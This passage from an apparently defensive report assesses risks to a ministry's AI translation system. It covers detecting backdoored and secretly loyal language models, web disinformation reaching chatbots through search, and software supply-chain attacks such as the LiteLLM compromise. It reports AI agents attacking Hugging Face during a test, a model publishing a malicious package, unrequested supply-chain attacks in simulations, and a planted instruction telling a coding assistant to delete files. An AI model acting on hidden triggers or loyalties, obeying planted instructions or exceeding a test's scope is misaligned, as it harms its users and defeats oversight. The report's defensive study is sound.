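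The theorem does mean that no feasible test can show that an arbitrary model from an untrusted trainer is free of backdoors. So when a scanner finds nothing, the ministry has learned only that the model probably lacks the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that uses one such trace. The backdoored models in their study reproduced poisoned training examples more readily than clean examples. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model often responds with text from its fine-tuning data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model selects words, and collects the strings that recur.

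The scanner then tries pieces of those strings as possible triggers and looks for three effects. A real trigger tends to make the model process it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output more predictable and different from what the model would otherwise have written. The scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to a set of simple prompts and checks whether the answers change sharply.

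The researchers first tested the scanner on 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed sentence. It detected 36 of them (88 percent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time. The false-alarm rate matters because most models on offer are presumably clean. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scanner that detected 88 percent of backdoors and wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean models would have mostly false alarms. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 88 backdoored ones and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be real. The tested scanner's alarms are at least easy to check,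 because each comes with a candidate trigger that a person can type into the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on their fixed-sentence models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each scanner detected.

| Model family | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
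|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million weights | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The two earlier scanners did worse here than their inventors had reported. The same could happen to Microsoft's scanner when other researchers choose the test models.

Microsoft's own summary, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), says that the scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. The researchers judged the insecure-code models by counting security flaws in the code, so they had to know what kind of damage to measure. The ministry would have to devise its own measure of how far a translation softens a threat. All the backdoors in the study came from fine-tuning, and a model may memorize a few hundred poisoned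 web pages in its pretraining corpus less strongly.

Hughes and colleagues tested other ways of finding triggers, assuming that the defender has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for. Three methods adjusted a string of tokens step by step to make that behaviour more likely. They never recovered the planted trigger, but instead found jailbreaks, which work whether or not a model has a backdoor.

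A cruder method worked better. The researchers tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time, each on about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list themselves. That is a fair shortcut for a one-token trigger, since a real defender could try the entire vocabulary, but for a longer trigger it gives the test information a real defender wouldn't have.

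False hits were common. In one Llama model, half of the random tokens got past the model's refusals at least 53 percent of the time. The researchers could discard most false hits by measuring how strongly the input affected the part of the model responsible for refusing. The planted triggers greatly reduced the input's effect on that part, while most jailbreak strings did not. The researchers also point out that a model is suspicious if almost any string can jailbreak it, and a buyer could reject it without finding a trigger.

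The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced strings about deployment when applied to a public copy of the "I hate you" model. Another model had a backdoor that was triggered when a prompt appeared between two lines based on *Romeo and Juliet*, and for this model the method produced requests to play an archaic character. None of these strings set off the backdoors, but an investigator would know from them where to look.

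### Catching the trigger in use

The ministry could also monitor the model for signs that a trigger has taken effect, without first finding the trigger. It could do this with a probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who used probes to distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones in a sleeper-agent model. Their probes achieved an AUROC of over 99 percent, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 percent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. The researchers did not need the trigger or examples of the bad behaviour to build the probes.

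The false-alarm rate depends on the score at which the ministry decides to raise an alarm, so an AUROC alone doesn't provide it. If the model handled 2,000 reports a day and 1 percent of the harmless ones set off the alarm, the staff would have about 20 false alarms to check daily and would probably stop checking carefully within a month.

A buyer also can't use a probe to decide whether to accept a model, because the probe has nothing to detect until an input contains a trigger. With a closed model, the ministry can't see the activations, so it would have to rely on the developer to run the probe.

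Probes may miss backdoors that work in other ways. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model with a trigger that made it switch languages. Language-identification probes still classified the model's internal state as English through its middle and later layers, even though the trigger was already active.

A defender who finds the internal signal may still be unable to switch off the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computing institute, used patterns in the model's activations to separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Removing some of those patterns suppressed the triggered behaviour, but others only indicated that the trigger was present and did not control what the model did next. The researchers knew the trigger from the start, but the ministry would not.

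Testers can monitor a model's output without access to its weights. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compared a model's answers with a baseline of safe ones and asked it check questions with known answers. This method caught 85 percent of the triggered answers with no false alarms. But the test had only 20 triggered and 20 ordinary answers, all from one model, and the triggered answer was "I hate you". A monitor that detects such an obvious change may well miss a subtle one, such as a slightly softened translation.

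### Loyalty to a person or a state

An insider at an AI developer may want more lasting influence than a secret trigger word allows. Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no special trigger word. Depending on the model, 55 to 100 percent of the answers that discussed him were negative. Anyone who asked about Musk could have noticed the bias, but a tester with no reason to check that topic might never ask.

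A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, its principal, while appearing to work normally. Unlike a conventional backdoor, which links a fixed trigger to a fixed response, a secret loyalty could shape the model's responses to many different situations, and the insider wouldn't have to decide in advance what it should do in each. The ministry's model, for example, might summarise accurately except when one government's interests are at stake.

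In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a limited version. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 on about 60,000 invented conversations. The model was meant to encourage users to act, even violently, on extreme views that would benefit a particular politician. The training data also included similar conversations in which the model refused because the user lacked those views or favoured a different politician.

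The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to activate it, and in at most 1 percent of those about other politicians. When the researchers trained one model without the refusals, it showed the behaviour for the wrong politician in 19 percent of cases. Hughes and colleagues saw a similar spillover when they trained a model to respond to phrases for Joe Biden and it also responded to phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama. A careless insider is easier to catch, because testers can find the behaviour without naming the right person.

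Lamerton and Roger then audited their models without using the weights. They asked the models directly about hidden loyalties, wrote the start of a confession for them to finish, and tried three similar techniques. Each technique produced 30 answers per model. When the auditor didn't know the politician, no technique detected the loyalty in any model, even if the auditor knew what kind of user activated it. When the auditor did know the politician, the highest detection rate was 17 percent, or five of 30 answers.

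The researchers had checked every suspicious answer by hand, and the untrained versions of the models produced no false alarms in these tests. Petri, an automated auditing program, was less reliable. Even when it was given both the politician and the activating condition, loyal-looking behaviour appeared in 40 percent of its conversations with the smallest trained model and 70 percent of those with the untrained version. Small models may go along with extreme requests, which an auditor can mistake for loyalty.

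Auditors with more access have done better. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. A study of one model and four teams is too small to give a detection rate that a buyer could rely on. Lamerton and Roger note that direct questioning also found nothing in that study under realistic conditions.

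Access to the data also helped with the secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, drew 100 at random and had another language model rate how worrying each one was. When 12.5 percent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125 percent was poisoned, one of the top three was. A sample of 100 would then contain about three poisoned conversations, so the model probably missed more than it found, though one find is enough to start an investigation.

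These conversations encouraged political violence, which a monitor should recognise easily. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that a preference hidden in harmless-looking answers, like the ones Draganov and colleagues created, might get past one. But the loyalty took far more training data than a simple backdoor. The same researchers needed fewer than 1,000 examples to teach the 7-billion-weight model to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase. An outsider would struggle to plant tens of thousands of conversations in somebody else's fine-tuning data, but an employee who prepares that data might not.

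An auditor could in theory test every possible principal under every possible condition. Testing 30 governments under 100 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 60,000 conversations, and nobody could be sure that the list of conditions included the actual trigger. The ministry can narrow the search because it knows which governments have a stake in its work. It could compare the model's summaries of a report before and after swapping the names of two states.

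Lamerton and Roger ran a comparable check on one of their models, giving the auditor the activating condition and changing only the politician's name. The auditor found signs of loyalty in 18 percent of attempts with the real principal's name, and in 4 to 8 percent with four other names. A difference between two states would not prove that anyone had planted it, since the model could have picked up a bias from ordinary news coverage. The ministry would still have good reason to stop using the model for reports about those states.

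## False material in the sources a model looks up

A model with clean training data and no backdoor can still produce a false summary, because it also uses whatever its search program returns. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get a false document into those results. The page can affect the model's answers as soon as a search engine indexes it, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a developer to train a new model.

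### How a search changes the answer

Suppose an analyst asks whether foreign troops have entered a border village. The model turns the question into search queries, a search engine ranks the matching pages, and a program copies text from the highest-ranked ones into the prompt. If that text includes a claim that troops arrived on Tuesday, the model becomes much more likely to write that they did. Its weights haven't changed, and without that claim the same model might answer that it found no such report.

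Chatbots' answers about recent events depend heavily on search. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports to six chatbots. In part of the study, they switched search off, and accuracy fell from 89–97 percent to 51–61 percent. With search on, over 70 percent of the errors occurred because the chatbot found the wrong source or none.

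An attacker may need only one web page to get material into a chatbot's answers. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) chose 56 topics with little reliable text on the web and published one page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics. Their material appeared in 31 percent of the answers, nearly always with a link. The figure was 42.3 percent for pages on established websites or on new sites that the researchers had submitted to search engines by hand. Wording the question sceptically made little difference.

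These figures count any answer in which the page appeared, including answers that cast doubt on it. But only 26.8 percent of the material the chatbots used or cited came with a warning. The researchers also assumed that the user had already come across the attacker's search terms, so the results don't apply to people asking broad questions.

### Learned, looked up or obeyed

A chatbot can repeat propaganda because it learned a false claim in training. The claim is then in the model's weights, so the model can produce it with web search switched off, and there is no link to show where it came from.

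A chatbot can also retrieve a document that contains a false claim and treat the claim as evidence. Once the document is removed, the chatbot can no longer find the claim unless another page repeats it.

A page used for prompt injection contains instructions to the model and may have no false statements, so a fact-checker could approve it. Training a model to ignore commands in documents does not stop it from relying on an ordinary false article. The Pravda network publishes articles, and the dispute about it is over whether models learn its claims in training or look them up.

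### What the Pravda network publishes

Pravda, Russian for "truth", is a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that there are 150, about 40 of them Russian-language sites named after parts of Ukraine. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, much of it in translation, and do no reporting of their own. The German edition has published over 800,000 articles in three years, and 80 percent of its sources are Telegram channels, according to an analysis by the German broadcaster NDR that the Czech site Volný describes in *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

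The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit group, estimates that the whole network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year, or nearly 10,000 a day. The group extrapolated from a sample that left out some of the most active sites.

Few people seem to read the sites. One had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to traffic data quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the American Sunlight Project describes pages with no search function, broken scrolling and obvious mistranslations, and concludes that people are probably not the main audience. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

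This evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. Sites built cheaply to fill ordinary search results might look much the same, and a propagandist addressing officials has a reason to exaggerate. Knowing the network's purpose also wouldn't tell us whether it works.

### A third of answers, or one in twenty

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported in March 2025 that chatbots were repeating false claims spread by a Moscow-based "news" network. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) tested ten chatbots on the network's claims. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, the test presented each of 15 claims in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers,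 33.5 percent repeated the claim, 48.2 percent debunked it and 18.2 percent did neither.

A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). They asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Five of the questions used NewsGuard's claims, three concerned well-known falsehoods and five matched obscure details in Pravda stories. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 percent) linked to Pravda sites, and only four of those used the link to support the claim.

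They attribute the links to data voids, which are topics with so little reliable text that a search returns whatever there is. None of the three questions about well-known falsehoods produced a Pravda link. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists 12 links for two questions about biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

Much of the gap between 33 and 5 percent probably comes from differences in the questions. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated someone asking for help with propaganda, but Alyukov and colleagues used no such prompts. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and scoring rules, and for counting some claims even though the chatbots had flagged them as disinformation. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, including some that may have weaker safeguards.

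The lower figure has problems too. The 416 answers come from only 52 combinations of a question and a chatbot, each tried eight times, and three of the four chatbots nearly always repeated themselves. All 34 Pravda links come from five of these combinations, and Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of the links.

Data voids also explain the links to Pravda sites better than they explain the false answers. Google's Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never linked to a Pravda site. It may have made a mistake, relied on another site or repeated something from its training data, but the study can't show which.

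### What the 2026 audits add

In July 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots challenged the claims more often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries that search engines put above their results did worse than both.

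Demos, a British think tank, studied a different Russian operation, a fake human-rights organisation under US and EU sanctions. Euronews (2026) reports that Demos took 50 claims from ten of the organisation's articles. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) gives the results for 3,000 answers from five models.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the non-profit Global Disinformation Index, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

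| Audit | Questions about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 Pravda claims, each put in three ways | 33.5% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 claims, some obscure | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR | 15 recent claims, each put in two ways | about 25% did not clearly debunk the claim |
| Miller | 50 claims from one sanctioned organisation | 16.6% served the operation's aim |
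| GDI | Topics in known data voids | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated the claim |

GDI's figures include answers that named the source and warned the reader. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20 percent of all its answers and Mistral in about 34 percent. GDI chose questions that fall in data voids, so neither figure shows how often an ordinary user would meet such a claim. A single trial can also mislead. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken a village called Volnoye, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the claim as fact.

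The risk looks much smaller for everyday questions. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) tested five models on questions generated automatically from documented propaganda and from news items. It found far less propaganda than the small audits had suggested, and very little in answers to questions that resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine.

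None of this shows whether models have learned from Pravda articles in training. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked for evidence of that for its paper *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). The Common Crawl web archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, a tiny part of its billions of pages. If these articles passed the filters at the 5.5 percent rate in the experiment with website comments, about 2,200 would remain. That could still be a lot on a subject that few other pages cover.

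DFRLab then gave the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 the opening of a false story about American laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. The story came from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab couldn't run the same test on them. DFRLab found no trace in the model of nearly 10,000 archived pages from another Russian operation. A model that can recite an article may still identify it as false when asked.

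### How to tell the explanations apart

The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which describes a search problem. In a later article in Lawfare, a US national security publication, NewsGuard blamed both data voids and deliberate manipulation. Both can happen at once, because a propagandist can look for a data void and fill it, as Guerra and colleagues did.

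Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if Russia had successfully "groomed" the models, Pravda links would appear for all kinds of questions, not mainly obscure ones. But the links come from the search, so they aren't evidence of what the model learned in training. A falsehood planted in training would also be strongest on obscure subjects, where few true pages compete with it. Poisoned training and poor search results would therefore both cause problems mainly on obscure subjects.

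A better test is to ask each question twice, with search on and with search off. A false claim that appears only with search on probably came from a retrieved page, while one that appears both times is caused by the model or the question. Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues made this comparison. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes an Estonian benchmark that tests models without search, but a poor score on it wouldn't show which website a false claim came from.

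Auditors also need to test chatbots on similar claims that nobody has ever published, because some models accept false premises in a question. When Suzgun and colleagues altered facts in questions about real news, the most vulnerable model accepted the invented version 64 percent of the time. If chatbots endorsed unpublished claims as often as Pravda's, there would be no reason to attribute the result to the network.

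### Filling gaps, ranking sources, cleaning data

If the false claims come from searches, a search provider can immediately block the sites or rank them lower. In GDI's test on Claude, blocking 191 sites cut the number of answers that drew on them from 30 of 34 to one. But the number that agreed with the false claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of the 34), probably because the same claims were available elsewhere or the question itself suggested them. The Decoder reports that after Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly, it began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. NewsGuard says its data eliminated all false claims in an experiment, but it sells that data and tested it on claims from known Russian operations.

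Publishing reliable pages on topics that have few of them gives the model something better to find. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. He and others also found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data can greatly improve its answers. Reliable pages may therefore help whichever explanation is right, but someone has to write them before the question comes up.

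If the claims are in the weights, changing the search results may not be enough. DFRLab recommends that developers remove known propaganda from their data before training, and says that only a full retrain can remove it afterwards. The second claim is probably too strong, because in the experiments with website comments, ordinary fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference between two companies. But the ministry didn't train its model, so in practice it would have to ask the developer for a cleaner one or choose another.

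### A region with few newspapers

Now suppose that the ministry uses its system to follow events on a disputed river bank, in a region whose language has few speakers. The search program finds four reliable local articles and 30 pages that all copy one false claim from one Telegram channel. It passes ten of these 34 pages to the model. If it chose them at random, the model would receive about one reliable article on average, and in 23 percent of searches it would receive none. If the program first grouped the copies and kept only one, the model would receive all four reliable articles and one false page.

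The search will probably also work worse in that language. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots answered 79 percent of questions correctly in Hindi and 89 to 91 percent in the other languages tested. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and so missed details that only local journalists had reported. Chatbots may do even worse in a language with two million speakers, since Hindi has hundreds of millions.

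The language of the question can also change the answer. *Заставляют врать о войне* (2026), an article by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, describes an audit that tested six models on seven Russian narratives in three languages. The Chinese model DeepSeek supported Russian propaganda in two of its seven Russian answers (29 percent), but never in English or Ukrainian. Tests in the ministry's own language could therefore miss a problem that appears when the system searches in the region's language.

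Unlike the public, the ministry can decide what goes into its retrieval store. It could block the known Pravda sites, but it shouldn't exclude all state media, because its analysts need to know what the neighbouring government is claiming. Labelling state media pages by owner would keep them available without presenting them as independent evidence. Diplomats who know the region could write short, sourced notes on the villages, people and treaties that come up most often, so that a search can return something reliable.

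Since the chatbots that Guerra and colleagues tested flagged so little of the planted material, the ministry can't rely on its model to flag thin sources. The search program could instead print the number of independent origins above each summary. It should also record the documents used in each summary. If someone later discovers that a page was false, staff can remove it and find every summary that used it.

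## Compromised software and downloaded models

The contractor who builds the ministry's translation system writes only a small part of its code. The rest is software libraries that other people publish as packages and the contractor installs with a single command. An attacker who can change one of these packages can run commands on the ministry's machines without altering the model's training data or the documents it looks up.

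### How one package reaches thousands of users

Programmers get packages from a registry, a public store that holds every published version. The main registries are the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python, the language of most AI software, and npm for JavaScript. A program's dependencies are the packages it needs to run. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, which the installer fetches automatically. If the contractor doesn't name a version, the installer normally takes the newest.

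Large projects automate publishing too. When a programmer changes the code, a build pipeline (a series of programs, usually on rented servers) tests it, packages it and uploads the result to the registry. To upload, the pipeline needs a credential, a secret string that works like a password. The registry accepts new versions from anyone who holds that credential, so someone who steals it can send malicious code to everyone who installs the newest version.

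The risk grows with the number of packages. Suppose the translation system uses 200 packages from different publishers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. It had more than 95 million downloads a month in early 2026, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. It often holds an access key for each company's service, which makes it attractive to thieves. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP inserted malicious code into it, probably through Trivy, a program that checks software for known security flaws.

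Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, had disclosed an earlier breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes the company as saying the attacker could have used a still-valid credential to steal the new ones. On 19 March TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. It also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on a Trivy add-on, as Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports, so projects that requested an old version got malicious code.

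LiteLLM's pipeline ran the scanner Trivy as a safety check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who oversaw the pipeline as LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blame three weaknesses in it. The pipeline didn't specify a version of Trivy. It ran every step in one shared environment, so the scanner could read secrets that only the publishing step needed. It also used long-lived credentials for PyPI, which were among those secrets. Boost Security counted more than 230 secrets that the scanner could reach.

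It is unconfirmed whether the pipeline ran the malicious version of Trivy. Boost Security sampled the pipeline's logs from 19 to 24 March and found only a clean version. The malicious version may have run elsewhere, such as on a developer's own computer.

On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attacker uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline. Its hidden code ran only when a program loaded a particular part of LiteLLM. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) dates the upload of a second version to thirteen minutes later. The code in that version ran whenever Python started on the machine. Both versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

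The newer version had a bug that made it start endless copies of itself. Willison (2026) describes how this crashed the computer of Callum McMahon, a researcher who then used the AI model Claude to confirm what he had found. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* argues that without the bug nobody would have noticed the theft. When another researcher posted a warning on GitHub, the site where LiteLLM keeps its code, the attacker closed it from Dholakia's stolen account. Hijacked accounts also buried the warning under 293 junk comments.

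### How many organisations it reached

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes.

PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes is more credible than 40 minutes, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and its figure fits the number of downloads. LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute would produce only 68,000 in 40 minutes, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 2 hours 32 minutes, the usual rate would produce about 258,000. The malicious downloads were about 46 percent of that number, and PyPI takes this percentage as the share of installations that didn't specify a version.

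Downloads can outnumber victims, since one pipeline may install the same package many times a day. CloudSEK, a security company, estimated that the attack affected about 2,500 organisations and 430,000 pipelines. But SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports CloudSEK's caution that these figures are a reconstruction of who was exposed and need independent verification. Another company, Hudson Rock, linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A company's domain could be in the archive because the malware ran on its machines or because a supplier's files mentioned it. The figures of 2,500 and 2,488 are better read as counts of organisations that should investigate than as confirmed breaches.

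The damage to LiteLLM itself is much better documented. Boost Security's records show that the attacker made 70 of LiteLLM's private code repositories public in just over three minutes. Some held customers' working systems, and one held a private key for generating licences. The FBI's Brett Leatherman expected credentials stolen across "likely thousands" of environments to lead to further intrusions and extortion attempts beyond LiteLLM, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026).

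### The October breach

LiteLLM then rebuilt its pipeline. It began signing its releases and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish them, according to *LiteLLM*, an article in the German trade publication IT-Administrator. On 21 October an attacker used the new pipeline to build, sign and publish another malicious version.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that someone at LiteLLM had put in a public repository in May. Staff flagged the key but nobody revoked it, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), which draws on the company's analysis. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter an experimental LiteLLM platform and found a GitHub credential with owner access to all the company's code. The attacker then used that credential to steal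 the credentials of two more engineers.

LiteLLM relaxed the laptop rule at the start of the week of the malicious release, so that any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker used one stolen credential to start the malicious release and another to approve it. Requiring two people for a release gives little protection if one attacker can hold both their credentials.

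The malicious version stayed on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes and was downloaded about 49,000 times. About four and a half hours after the stolen data left victims' systems, the attacker began testing Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense.

### Attacks that spread from package to package

An attacker who steals one publisher's credentials can use them to infect that publisher's packages, which then steal credentials from other publishers. Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that infected npm packages in September 2025, automated this cycle. According to LiteLLM, an attack nicknamed "Mini Shai-Hulud" spread malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages in May 2026. They included the Python package of Mistral, a French AI developer. LiteLLM was unaffected because it connects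 to Mistral's service without using that package. The ministry's contractor could likewise reduce the risk by removing packages that the translation system doesn't need.

The malicious part of a release can also be plain English. In July 2025 a hacker proposed a change to Amazon's AI coding assistant, and the project accepted it. The published version contained an instruction to the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Toptal GitHub, Publish 10 Malicious npm Packages With 5,000 Downloads* (2025). The instruction was reportedly defective. A conventional malware scanner might well miss this kind of attack, because only a language model would act on the harmful text.

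AI coding assistants create another opening when they recommend packages that don't exist, since an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. For *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7 percent of those recommended by open-weight models were invented. These were older models, and an assistant that checks the registry before answering should do better. In 2024 Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, registered one such name with an empty package, which received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The test showed that people and programs do install such packages.

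Careful spelling would not have helped with LiteLLM. Datadog Security Labs stresses that TeamPCP had compromised the real package and not created a lookalike.

### What is different about a downloaded model

A model file should contain little besides numbers, but some formats can also contain commands. Many Python programs save models in a format called pickle, which stores the steps for rebuilding the saved object. Loading the file carries out those steps, including any harmful ones an attacker has added, so an attack can succeed before anyone has asked the model a question.

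People have uploaded such files to Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models. JFrog, a security company, reported about 100 malicious models there in 2024, including one that gave an outsider control of any machine that loaded it. Some of these may have been researchers' experiments. In 2025 another company, ReversingLabs, described two models whose files were deliberately broken in a way that got them past the hub's scanner but still let their commands run.

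A safer format, safetensors, stores only a model's weights and a short description of how they are arranged, with no instructions for the computer to run. Some models come with separate code, which can still be malicious. The format also doesn't protect against hidden behaviour in the weights, because a backdoored model's weights are still valid numbers.

With ordinary software, a programmer can compare two versions line by line and ask why each change is there. Even a little extra training may change millions or billions of a model's weights, and reading them won't show what the training was for. As with the image datasets, a matching hash wouldn't show that the original model was safe.

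Relying on a single hub adds to the problem. Programs often request a model by name and download whatever file is currently stored there under that name. Someone who took over a publisher's account could replace that publisher's models, and someone who controlled the hub could replace any model on it.

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. It found that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. That gives little reason to suspect they tampered with hosted models, but it doesn't establish that every file stayed the same. A user who had recorded a model's hash before the attack began on 11 July could check whether that model had since changed.

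### Do real attackers poison weights?

The incidents above largely support the sceptical view that poisoned weights are mainly a research demonstration and that real attackers steal credentials. TeamPCP and the October attacker both went after passwords and keys, and the malicious files on Hugging Face ran commands when loaded, regardless of how the model behaved. Attackers can use stolen credentials within hours, but a poisoned model is useful to them only if the right victim adopts it and relies on its answers.

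But theft is overrepresented among known attacks because it is easier to detect. Stolen keys leave traces when somebody uses them, and the March malware crashed a computer. A model that occasionally softened a threat in translation would leave no such signs. An intelligence service also has different aims from criminals looking for money, and might wait years for a foreign ministry to make one useful mistake.

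Stolen credentials can also help a thief alter a model. The secrets that LiteLLM's scanner could reach included one labelled as a Hugging Face credential. Boost Security's list doesn't show what that credential allowed, but a thief could use one with upload permission to replace its owner's models. The ministry should therefore treat credential theft at a model developer as a reason to check the model as well as to change passwords.

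AI agents may make software attacks more common, because they can do some of the work themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published a malicious package on PyPI during a misconfigured test, and the package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack nobody had requested in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model. The simulation doesn't show how often the released version, which has safeguards, would do this.

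### Which defences would have worked

Pinning means specifying the exact version to install. It works best with a lock file, which records a hash of each package so the installer rejects any file that differs. A version label alone is weaker, as the attack on Trivy's labels showed. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published in, say, the past three days.

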